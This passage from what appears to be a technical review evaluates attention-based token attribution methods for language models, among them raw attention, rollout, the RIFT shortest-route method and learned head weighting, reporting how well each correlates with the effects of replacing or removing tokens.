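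### Where raw attention weights fail

Raw attention weights have the worst results in the gradient, deletion and alignment columns of the table, and their correlation with blank-out scores is near zero. They also gave the cue word less weight than random scores did, and they were the worst at ranking tokens in the removal tests that Cunningham and Cirone ran on current language models. The exception is the probing test, where they do slightly better than GlobEnc, ALTI and the gradient methods, but that test has only 12 data points.

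Part of this poor record may come from how researchers combine the weights. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested rollout on three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2 3B. The prompts asked for a value from a list of records, such as the letter in "river: M", or for a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. For each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time with others of the same kind and measured how much the model's support for the answer changed. Replacing tokens this way keeps the text more natural than masking them does.

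Rollout scores mostly reflected token position. Across the main test datasets, their correlation with closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54, so earlier tokens scored higher. Rollout adds up routes through the layers, and early tokens have far more of them. In a 28-layer model, 28 routes lead to the answer position from the token just before it, compared with about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

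Their own method, RIFT, uses the same attention weights as rollout and the same equal split with the residual connection, but it scores only the best route. Each step has a resistance of 1 divided by its weight, so a step with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total. The token's score is 1 divided by the lowest total resistance of any route. These scores had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing tokens, at least 0.23 higher than rollout's in every comparison. Since both methods used the same weights, the improvement must come from how RIFT combines them.

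Jin and colleagues also measured how noisy their reference was by comparing the effects of two random replacements for the same token. The correlation was only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effects of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77 to 96 percent of the correlation between two replacements. Without a similar measurement for blank-out scores, it is hard to judge whether Value Zeroing's correlation of 0.31 is low.

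Averaging the attention weights over heads can also work. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), an earlier study used this average to find which parts of a prompt a response relied on. For some language models, the average did almost as well as a separate model fitted to the effects of removing parts of the prompt many times, but for others it did not. The 2025 paper's method therefore learns how much each head should count instead of counting them all equally.
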